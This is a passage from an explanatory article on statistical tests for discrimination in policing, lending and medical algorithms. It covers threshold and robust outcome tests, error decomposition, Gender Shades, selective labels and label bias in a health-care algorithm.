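Officers seemed to need about half as much suspicion to search Black and Hispanic drivers as to search white drivers. Hit rates alone were a poor guide to these cut-offs. The hit rates for Black and white drivers were only three points apart, though the estimated cut-offs differed by a factor of two. The hit rate for Asian drivers was six points lower than for white drivers, but the cut-off was about the same.

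The two tests' results differed most clearly in Raleigh. Police there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggests discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test put the cut-off at 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests discrimination against Black drivers.

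Simoiu and colleagues give several reasons to believe the threshold test. One is that discrimination against white drivers would contradict earlier research, but this is weak support for a test meant to find out who faces discrimination. A better reason is that searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of Black drivers in Raleigh as in stops of white drivers. Such searches find contraband about half the time, so they could raise the hit rate for Black drivers without any change in the cut-off.

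The statewide result held up in several checks. When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week, they found similar cut-offs for every day, as expected. When they counted only searches that officers justified by probable cause, excluding those probably triggered by a driver's probation status, the estimated cut-offs were 40% for white drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The cut-off for white drivers was still higher than those for minority drivers, although the cut-off for Hispanic drivers had more than tripled.

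Some of the same researchers, working with others, have since used the method on larger datasets. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) replaced the beta distributions with curves that are easier to compute, cutting the running time from hours to minutes. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) collected data on more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. It also found evidence, based on search rates and hit rates, of a lower bar for searching Black and Hispanic drivers.

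The main objection to the threshold test is that its estimates depend on the assumptions that make it solvable. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) write that the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. Goel helped design the threshold test. In North Carolina, the fitted model closely reproduced the observed search and hit rates. But quite different cut-offs can produce the same rates, as in the example of the red and blue drivers, so a close fit is only limited evidence that the estimated cut-offs are right.

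A lower cut-off may also have a cause other than race. An officer might reasonably search for a more dangerous item on weaker evidence, and Simoiu and colleagues had no data on what officers suspected. Search standards might also vary between neighbourhoods within a department. Whether to adjust for neighbourhood differences depends partly on what counts as discrimination. Gaebler and Goel warn that if police use a lower cut-off in minority neighbourhoods but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike, comparing drivers only within neighbourhoods would hide the difference between neighbourhoods.

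### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler method that does not estimate cut-offs. Their robust outcome test indicates discrimination only when the benchmark test and the outcome test agree. In lending, this means that a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate among its borrowers. In policing, it means that officers search the group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. Any other combination is inconclusive. The lender in the worked example approves half of each group, so the robust test would be inconclusive, whereas the outcome test alone would wrongly indicate a double standard.

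Agreement between two fallible tests is not proof in general, as the second setting with red and blue drivers shows. Gaebler and Goel therefore assume that the risk distributions satisfy the monotone likelihood ratio property. This means that, as the chance of repaying increases, the share of applicants at each level who belong to group B either only rises or only falls.

If that holds, the group with the higher base rate will do at least as well on both selection rate and precision whenever the two groups face the same cut-off. Now suppose that group B has a lower selection rate and higher precision than group A. There are two possibilities:

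- If group B has the lower base rate, its precision could not exceed group A's under a shared cut-off. The lender must have been stricter with group B.
- If group B has the higher base rate, its selection rate could not be below group A's under a shared cut-off. Again, the lender must have been stricter with group B.

The auditor does not need to know which case applies. This is useful in lending, where the true base rates are uncertain because nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid.

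The assumption is most plausible when good and bad risks are about equally hard to tell apart in both groups. Gaebler and Goel's *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* gives an example where they are not, in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The bank approves 50% of a red group and 38% of a blue group, and 62% of red borrowers and 67% of blue borrowers repay. The robust test would wrongly indicate a stricter standard for the blue group, because that group's repayment probabilities are more widely spread.

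To find out how often this might matter, Gaebler and Goel estimated risk distributions from four sources: an online lending platform, COMPAS scores, police stops of pedestrians in New York, and law students' bar exam results. In each, the assumption held approximately but not exactly. These estimates are rough because the researchers lacked some information the decision-makers had. For loans, they also had to train their model only on people who had borrowed and guess each person's race from their name and address.

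They then simulated decisions using these distributions, with many pairs of cut-offs for the two groups. The standard outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, or against the group the simulated decision-makers favoured. The robust test was almost always right or inconclusive. Results were similar when the simulated decision-makers applied their cut-offs less consistently.

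Gaebler and Goel applied both tests to 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022. The robust test indicated discrimination against Black people in searches by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in searches by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The standard outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel consider this implausible given earlier studies, though several of those studies also relied on outcome or threshold tests. They could not check their assumption directly in the Californian data because officers recorded many details only when they searched someone.

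Across North Carolina, officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers and found contraband less often, so the robust test indicates discrimination, as does the other newer test, the threshold test. The robust test is inconclusive for Asian drivers. Search and hit rates both pointed to discrimination against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 individual departments and conflicted in 42, including Raleigh. The threshold test found a lower cut-off for Black drivers in nearly every department, but in the 42 where the rates conflicted, its result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the risk distributions.

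An inconclusive result does not mean that a decision-maker is fair. An earlier version of Gaebler and Goel's paper, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), explains why such results are especially likely when base rates are far apart. Under the same cut-off, a group with a much lower base rate has much lower precision, so a lender would have to be far stricter with it before its precision exceeded the other group's. A group with a much higher base rate has a higher selection rate, which would fall below the other group's only if its cut-off were far stricter. In either case, moderate discrimination can go undetected. The test also does not measure how large a double standard is.

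### When the auditor can see the scores

These tests exist because nobody can read a police officer's cut-off directly. An auditor can often read a classifier's cut-off, since it is a setting in the software. However, applying the same cut-off to every group sets the same standard only if the scores mean the same thing in each group. In an example from Gaebler and Goel, a bank's model underestimates how likely one group is to repay, so the bank unintentionally holds that group to a higher standard when it applies the same cut-off to everyone.

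COMPAS scores overstated women's risk relative to men's in Broward County. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women there with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that detained everyone with a score of 7 or more would therefore detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

An auditor with access to scores and outcomes can check whether one group faces a stricter standard by comparing each group's outcomes among people who scored just above the cut-off. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.70. If borrowers who scored between 0.70 and 0.72 repay 71% of the time in one group and 80% in another, the lender has held the second group to a stricter standard, regardless of each group's overall precision.

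Something similar is occasionally possible with human decisions. Gaebler and Goel cite work by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang on bail, which used the nearly random assignment of cases to estimate outcomes for defendants at the margin. They find the approach compelling, but it requires data on individual decision-makers as well as near-random assignment. With a classifier, the problem is more often that too few people are near the cut-off. In the worked example, the nearest members of group A are 25 points away from it, so an auditor could not make the comparison.

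## Is the model worse for one group, or are that group's cases harder to predict?

A lender that knows every applicant's true chance of repaying can still have lower precision and recall in one group. Real lenders have to estimate those chances from past borrowers, and their estimates may be worse for some groups than for others. When a model really does make more mistakes in group B, there are several possible causes:

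- The lender has had too few borrowers from group B to learn from.
- The model fits group B badly, for example because it assumes that income matters equally in both groups when it doesn't.
- The information that the lender collects predicts repayment less well in group B.
- Group B contains more applicants of a kind that is hard to predict in any group, such as the self-employed.

The confusion matrix can look the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. More data from group B would fix a shortage of examples, but it would help little if the lender isn't recording the relevant facts.

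### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error rate into three parts. If the lender trained the same type of model many times, each time on a new random sample of past borrowers, the models' predictions would differ for some applicants. The most common prediction for an applicant is the "main prediction". The best possible prediction is the one that would most often be right for people with that applicant's recorded features.

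- **Noise** is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction.
- **Bias** is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the best possible one.
- **Variance** is the error that arises when individual models differ from the main prediction.

"Bias" has a narrow statistical meaning here and accuses nobody of anything.

Suppose that 80% of applicants with a certain record repay. The best prediction is that they will all repay, and the 20% error that remains is noise. If a tenth of the trained models predict default instead, the expected error is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%, or 26%, and variance accounts for the extra six points. If most of the models predict default, the problem is bias, and any model that agrees with the majority is wrong 80% of the time.

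Averaging each part over a group's members and subtracting one group from the other gives:

error gap = (difference in noise) + (difference in bias) + (difference in variance)

For yes-or-no predictions, the averages are weighted so that the parts add up exactly. The formula works for the overall error rate, the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. Differences between groups in these parts can cancel out, so two groups with equal error rates may still have different problems. Each part is an average over the people in the group, so a different mix of cases can affect all three.

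| Part that differs | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Few examples from one group, or very varied members, together with a flexible model | Collect more training examples from that group |
| Bias | A model too rigid to fit both groups | Use a more flexible model |
| Noise | Features that predict the outcome less well in one group | Record additional features |

Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can be expected to close the gap without new information or added bias or variance. Many methods for making classifiers fairer add bias or variance, which worsens predictions for the group whose outcomes the model predicted better. Chen and colleagues consider this hard to justify in medicine, where a worse prediction can endanger a patient.

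One test of this analysis used census records of 32,561 people and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's overall error rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men. However, its false-negative rate was higher for women. It missed 45% of high-earning women, compared with 39% of high-earning men.

The gaps in overall error and false-negative rates seem to have different causes. Chen and colleagues estimated that even the best possible model would misclassify 10–19% of men but only 4–7% of women, so noise could explain much of the gap in overall error. The gap in false-negative rates shrank by 40% when they increased the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000, which suggests that variance caused part of it. But they projected that about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

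Part of the remainder may come from missing information about certain jobs. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain male managers' salaries better than female managers', in which case more detailed job categories might help.

A group's share of the training data does not reliably predict a model's error rate for that group. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 hospital patients from notes made early in their intensive care. White patients made up 71% of the sample, but the error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. It was much higher for Black patients than for Hispanic patients, even though similar shares of the two groups died (about 11% and 10%). Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30%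 across ethnic groups, so Chen and colleagues recommend looking for clusters of patients with large differences like this before deciding what further data to collect.

### Gender Shades

Noise is unlikely to explain a gap between groups when the task is easy for people. In 2017, several companies sold software that labelled the face in a photo as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether this software worked equally well for people with different skin colours.

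Existing collections of test photos contained few people with dark skin, and in one US government collection only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new collection.

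The share of each group that the three products misclassified was:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Buolamwini and Gebru swap the usual names for precision and recall. They call one minus these error rates the "positive predictive value", which normally means precision, but these figures are recall, such as the share of women whom the software labelled as women. The figures they call the "true-positive rate" are precision.

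Base rates cannot explain the gap, since everyone in the group with the highest error rate has the same correct label. Picture quality was a more plausible explanation, because the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned South African women and none of the other South Africans. This was the same pattern as in the full collection, although only 91 of the 437 South Africans had lighter skin.

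The best evidence that the products were at fault came from a second test in August 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The difference between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Both tests used the same portraits, so the portraits must have contained enough information for the lower error rates, and most of the original gap was due to bias or variance.

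It is less clear which of the two was responsible. IBM and Microsoft stressed the importance of training data, but outsiders could not see what data they had used or what else they had changed. The companies might also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait, in which case the improvement would be smaller on other kinds of image. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in the second audit.

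Gaps have persisted in other face-analysis tasks. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms that decide whether two photos show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Differences between groups remained in NIST's latest results in September 2026, although the leading algorithms had changed, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). NIST also tests software that estimates age from a face, and how the products rank depends partly on demographics, according to *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026).

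Gender classifiers still make more mistakes about women in at least some tests. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) describes a test of three classifiers, InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace, on AI-generated faces. They misclassified women more often than men even when the faces had neutral expressions. With one image generator, InsightFace correctly classified 85% of happy women's faces but only 28.5% of unhappy ones. But synthetic faces are weaker evidence than portraits of real people, because the image generator may have caused some of the errors.

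### Why the best possible model can still perform unequally

Fixing a faulty model does not guarantee equal performance. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider a model with no bias or variance, which gives everyone the true chance of the outcome given the available information. They ask how it would perform if groups differed in one of four ways:

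| Difference | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features | The chance of the outcome for people with the same features | Group B has more self-employed applicants, but they repay as often as those in group A |
| Outcome shift | The chance of the outcome for people with the same features | The mix of features | Self-employment is equally common, but self-employed people in group B repay less often for some unrecorded reason |
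| Label shift | The base rate | The features of people with the same outcome | A disease is more common in one group but causes the same symptoms in both |
| Presentation shift | The features of people with the same outcome | The base rate | A disease is equally common in both groups but causes different symptoms |

Covariate shift and outcome shift suit cases where the features influence the outcome, as income influences repayment. Label shift and presentation shift suit cases where the outcome produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Groups can differ in several of these ways at once.

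Under any of these four shifts, even the best possible model may perform better in one group than in another. Any performance measure is an average over a group's scores and outcomes, and each shift changes what goes into that average. Under covariate shift, one group may have more people whose chance of the outcome is close to 50%, and any model will often be wrong about them. Under presentation shift, the disease may cause clear symptoms in one group and vague ones in the other, so even the best model will miss more cases in the second group. Infra-marginality also results from such differences between groups.

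Recall should be equal across groups under label shift if the model does not use group membership. Suppose 90% of good payers and 30% of bad payers have a clean payment record, whichever group they belong to. Group A has 800 good payers and 200 bad ones, while group B has 100 of each. The lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying.

| | Model without group membership | Model with group membership |
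|---|---|---|
| Score for a clean record in group A | 90% | 92% |
| Score for a clean record in group B | 90% | 75% |
| Recall in group A | 90% | 90% |
| Recall in group B | 90% | 0% |

The model without group membership approves everyone with a clean record, so it approves 90% of the good payers in each group. The model with group membership has more accurate scores, but it refuses everyone in group B. Recall was equal in the first model only because it overestimated how likely group B applicants with clean records were to repay.

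Under label shift, good payers in both groups have the same distribution of features. Any model that doesn't use group membership, even a bad one, therefore gives them the same distribution of scores and has equal recall for both groups. If an auditor finds a recall gap in such a model that is too large to be due to chance, good payers in the two groups must differ in their recorded features.

### Controlled evaluation

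Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to test whether a particular difference between groups explains a performance gap. The auditor reweights the whole population to resemble one group in that respect, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group.

Suppose that a lender's model classifies 90% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed applicants correctly in both groups, but group B has far more self-employed applicants:

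| Classified correctly | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 576 of 640 | 36 of 40 | 612 of 680 |
| Self-employed | 112 of 160 | 112 of 160 | 224 of 320 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 74% | 83.6% |

Each person's weight is the chance that someone with their features belongs to group B, which is 40/680 for salaried applicants and 160/320 for the self-employed. The weights add up to 200, and the weighted number of correct decisions is 612 × 40/680 + 224 × 160/320, or 148. The reweighted accuracy is therefore 148 out of 200, or 74%, the same as in group B, so the mix of applicants explains the whole gap.

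Now suppose the model is right about only 96 of the 160 self-employed applicants in group B. The group's accuracy falls to 66%, while the reweighted accuracy is 70%, so the mix of applicants no longer explains the whole gap. The remaining four-point gap understates the difference between the groups because the comparison population includes group B. If the auditor reweighted only group A, its accuracy would be 74%, eight points higher than group B's.

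If there are many features, the auditor can train a second model to estimate each person's chance of belonging to the group. The auditor can also match the population to the group on the outcome or the score instead of features. Matching on the outcome gives the two the same base rate, and it accounts for the gap under label shift if the model doesn't use group membership. Matching on the score tests for calibration across groups.

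The method has a serious limitation, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. In the first version of the example, the model might be right about only 70% of self-employed applicants because the lender trained it mostly on salaried ones. Suppose a better model would be right about 85% of them. Accuracy would then be 89% in group A and 86% in group B, shrinking the gap from twelve points to three. Most of the original gap came from poor fit, yet under controlled evaluation all of it would have appeared to come from the mix of applicants. A gap that features explain may therefore still be partly the result of a poorly fitted model.

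Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to Californian census data from 2013 to 2018. They compared racial and ethnic groups on two predictions: whether a working adult earned more than $50,000, and whether someone aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance.

The recorded features explained more of the performance gaps for income than for health insurance, where they generally did not explain the gaps. Adding group membership to the model's inputs improved income predictions only slightly, but it improved health insurance predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded features thus seem to differ by group in how likely they are to have public insurance, for reasons that cannot be determined from the data.

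### The chest X-ray dispute

Researchers have disagreed about how to interpret this kind of gap in medicine. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models to read chest X-rays and measured how often the models labelled sick patients as healthy. The models made this mistake more often with several groups, including women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers warned that such models could worsen inequalities in care.

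Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* that the data could not show whether the gap came from the models, the mix of patients or the labels. The groups differed in their make-up and in how common disease was. The labels were diagnoses that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and the software may have made more mistakes for some groups.

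Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) later tested part of this explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They resampled the test data so that the groups had more similar characteristics and disease rates, much as controlled evaluation does by reweighting. The gaps shrank but did not disappear, so differences between the patients explained some of the gaps. The result doesn't show how much of the remaining gaps came from the models and how much from the labels.

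Leaving race out of a model's inputs does not answer this question either, because models can often recognise a patient's race from the X-ray itself. Pfohl and colleagues show that when features reveal group membership almost perfectly, the best model behaves much the same whether or not group membership is an input. In that case, sick patients' images also differ between groups, so label shift cannot hold and there is no reason to expect equal recall.

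### Checks that separate the explanations

An auditor who can retrain the model can start with learning curves. This means training the model on larger and larger samples and plotting each group's error. Chen and colleagues found that the following curve fits well, where n is the number of training examples:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the data grow, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If group B's error is still falling steeply while group A's has levelled off, more examples from group B should narrow the gap. If both have levelled off, more data of the same kind will not help. However, δ is hard to estimate from small samples, and it does not separate bias from noise.

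The auditor can separate the model's errors from noise by training a more flexible model on the same features. Noise is the same for every model that uses those features, so if the new model narrows the gap by improving predictions for group B, the old model caused part of the gap. If several very different models all leave the same gap, noise is more likely the cause, and the next step is to look for better features.

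Checking calibration by group is easier because it needs no retraining. If group B applicants repay more often than group A applicants with the same score, the model underestimates group B relative to group A and could be improved. Good calibration proves much less, since a model that gives every applicant their group's base rate as a score is also calibrated.

The auditor can also train one model with group membership as an input and one without. If adding it improves predictions for group B, the other features predict the outcome differently in the two groups, and the model without it was a compromise between them. If adding it makes no difference, either the features predict the outcome in the same way for both groups or they already reveal each person's group. Recall is a poor measure for this comparison. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, adding group membership often raised recall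 while making the model worse at identifying negative cases, or the reverse. Log loss, which penalises scores that are far from the actual outcome, improved more consistently.

Training a separate model for each group has had mixed results. In the Californian income data, people in a small combined group of Native Americans and Pacific Islanders had a different chance of high earnings than other people with the same score. Separate models corrected this, but adding group membership to a shared model did not. But in early experiments, Chen and colleagues found that separate models increased the error rates of both groups, because each model was trained on data from fewer people.

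## Can the recorded outcomes and group labels be trusted?

Every performance measure compares a classifier's decisions with a record of what happened to people afterwards. An audit then sorts those people by a record of their group. Either record may be incomplete or wrong, which can create, hide or reverse a performance gap between groups. Reweighting the data, as in controlled evaluation, does not help if the new figures are calculated from the same faulty record.

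### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the worked example, the auditor knew how refused applicants would have behaved. A real lender sees only that 90 of group B's 120 approved applicants repaid, so it knows that precision is 75%. It learns nothing about the 80 people it refused. Researchers call such records selective labels, because a past decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. Precision and the selection rate are safe, but the other measures depend on how many of the 80 would have repaid:

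| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 0 of 80 | 8 of 80 | 40 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False-negative rate | 0% | 8.2% | 30.8% | 47.1% |
| False-positive rate | 27.3% | 29.4% | 42.9% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 81% | 65% | 45% |

The lender also refused 220 people in group A, where 720 borrowers repaid, so that group's false-negative rate could be anywhere from 0% to 23.4%. The lender's records are therefore consistent with a false-negative rate up to 47 points higher in group B or up to 23 points higher in group A.

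Testing a model only on people whose outcomes are known can get the direction of a gap between groups wrong. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this approach naive. Suppose the lender tests a new model on its past borrowers. The model approves 576 of the 720 good payers in group A and 81 of the 90 in group B, so its recall appears to be 80% in group A and 90% in group B. Suppose also that 80 of the people the lender refused in group A and 40 of those it refused in group B would have repaid, and that the new model would approve 64 of the 80 but only 10 of the 40. Its true recall is then 80% in group A (640 of 800) and 70% in group B (91 of 130).

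Medicine has long had the same problem, known as verification bias. Doctors know for certain whether a patient has a disease only if they order the definitive test, so a model's results among tested patients may differ from its results among everyone who might be ill.

### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

The simplest way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that past decisions were right. If every refused applicant counts as a defaulter, the existing classifier has a false-negative rate of zero in every group, no matter whom it turned away. According to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a case study on predicting recovery after cardiac arrest, this assumption is ubiquitous in biomedical research. When doctors withdraw life support from a patient, nobody can know whether that patient would have recovered. A model trained on such records as if the doctors were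 always right may repeat their mistakes, and the resulting deaths will seem to confirm its predictions.

Lenders more often use reject inference, a family of methods that use approved applicants' behaviour to estimate how refused ones would have behaved. Suppose 100 of group B's applicants have a long credit history and 100 have a short one. The lender approved everyone with a long history, and 80 repaid. After interviews, it approved 20 of those with a short history, and 10 repaid. If the 80 refused applicants are like the approved ones with short histories, 40 of them would have repaid. The lender therefore refused 40 of the 130 applicants who repaid or would have, a false-negative rate of 30.8%.

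Weighting gives the same answer. The lender approved a fifth of the applicants with short histories, so each approved applicant represents five. The 10 who repaid therefore represent 50 good payers, 40 of whom the lender refused. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines weighting with a model of the outcome. This kind of estimator is called "doubly robust" because it can still be right if either the weights or the outcome model is wrong, but not both.

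All these versions assume that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among applicants with the same recorded features, those the lender approved were no more likely to repay than those it refused. In the example, the interviews would then have been no help in picking reliable borrowers. If they did help, perhaps only 8 of the 80 would have repaid, and the false-negative rate would be 8.2%. The assumption is doubtful in medicine too. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which is about detecting acute heart problems from electrocardiograms, describes doctors choosing whom to test partly on the basis of clinical information that the model never receives.

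Reject inference also needs some approvals among every kind of applicant. If the lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, it has no comparable borrowers to learn from, so its model must extrapolate, which Mitchell and colleagues warn machine-learning models can do badly. Good calibration among past borrowers does not rule out the problem. Pfohl and colleagues show that if selection depends on the outcome as well as on people's features or group, even the best possible model of the selected people can be miscalibrated for the whole population, and differently for each group.

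A lender can avoid these assumptions by approving a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If it lends to 20 of the 80 and 10 repay, the best estimate is that 40 of the 80 would have repaid, though a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error. Any defaults harm both the lender and the borrowers. In courts and hospitals, the harm from such an experiment may be unacceptable. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that high stakes make careful evaluation both essential and harder to do.

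### Learning from lenient decision-makers

Some human decision-makers are more lenient than others, and these differences can sometimes substitute for an experiment. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses them in a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. The most lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, and a stricter one releases 70. The researchers take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and remove the 20 whom a model rates as riskiest. They know how the remaining 70 behaved, so they can compare the model's choices with the stricter judge's at the same release rate.

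Contraction works best if the model would also have detained most of the ten defendants the lenient judge detained. It compares how often released defendants cause trouble, which is a comparison of precision. It does not measure how many detained defendants would have behaved well.

Differences in leniency between loan officers can also narrow the range for the false-negative rate. Suppose that one officer handled all 200 of group B's applicants and approved 120, and that a more lenient colleague was randomly assigned 200 similar applicants and approved 160, of whom 112 repaid. Leaving chance aside, the first officer's applicants must then have included at least 112 good payers, and at most 152 (if all 40 people the colleague refused would have repaid). The first officer approved 90 good payers, and so refused between 22 and 62. The false-negative rate is therefore between 20% and 41%, rather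 than between 0% and 47%.

We can narrow the range to a single estimate by also assuming that the repayment rate falls in a straight line as the approval rate rises. The first officer approved 60% of applicants, and 75% of those borrowers repaid. The colleague approved 80%, and 70% repaid. On that line, 65% would repay if an officer approved everyone. That implies 130 good payers among the 200 applicants and a false-negative rate of 30.8%.

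Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used this kind of extrapolation to study bail in New York City, where judges are assigned almost at random. They estimated that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or face rearrest if released. One reason was that Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They then built an algorithm that removed the difference in scores. It also reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 12.1%, because they had corrected for the missing outcomes. Their estimates depend on the extrapolation, since no judge releases everyone, but the extrapolation is fairly short because several judges have high release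 rates.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

An auditor without an experiment or lenient decision-makers to draw on can still report bounds. Bounds calculated without assumptions, such as the 0% to 47.1% for group B, are often too wide to be useful. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) narrows them by limiting how far the unseen outcomes may differ from the observed ones. For example, the auditor might assume that refused applicants with short credit histories would repay no more often than approved ones (50%), but at least a fifth as often (10%). The false-negative rate is then between 8.2% and 30.8%. The auditor has to defend those limits with knowledge of how the lender makes decisions, because the repayment records cannot confirm them.

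Even without such limits, a firm conclusion is sometimes possible when outcomes are missing. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) measure fairness by the gap in selection rates between groups, which can be calculated without outcomes. Their test can sometimes prove that an existing classifier is needlessly bad. In those cases, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

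This could matter in US employment law, which can make a selection procedure unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests. But the result does not cover gaps in recall. For other measures, Liu and colleagues still assume that outcomes are missing at random, and they have not yet published applications to real data.

### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

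A complete record can still be wrong, and even random mistakes can distort a comparison if they are more common in one group. Suppose a model diagnoses 90% of both younger and older patients correctly, but the recorded diagnosis is wrong for a random 10% of the older ones. The model will agree with the record for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of older patients, so an audit will find an eight-point accuracy gap even though the model is equally accurate for both groups. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites evidence that labels in standard chest X-ray datasets were least reliable for the oldest patients.

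Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the one that matters, and it varies by group. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many US health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Software of this type is applied to about 200 million people a year. Selection is the favourable outcome, so a false negative is a sick patient the software does not select.

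Obermeyer and colleagues obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the following year about equally well for both races. Among patients with the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked calibration against cost would have found little wrong. But among patients at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Since these patients had the same score, differences in score distributions cannot explain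 the gap in health.

This is because hospitals and insurers spend $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty can still keep people from getting care, for instance if they lack transport or childcare, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes may also reduce the care Black patients receive.

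A model can predict the recorded label perfectly and still miss sick patients. Suppose two groups each contain 100 very sick patients, a programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000, and no healthy patient's cost is that high. In the first group, 80 of the sick patients reach that cost, and in the second only 50 do. If the auditor uses cost as the outcome, a model that predicts cost perfectly has 100% precision, recall and accuracy in both groups. If the auditor uses sickness instead, the model's recall is 80% in the first group and 50% in the second.

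To estimate how much this mattered at the hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same inputs, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest:

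| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

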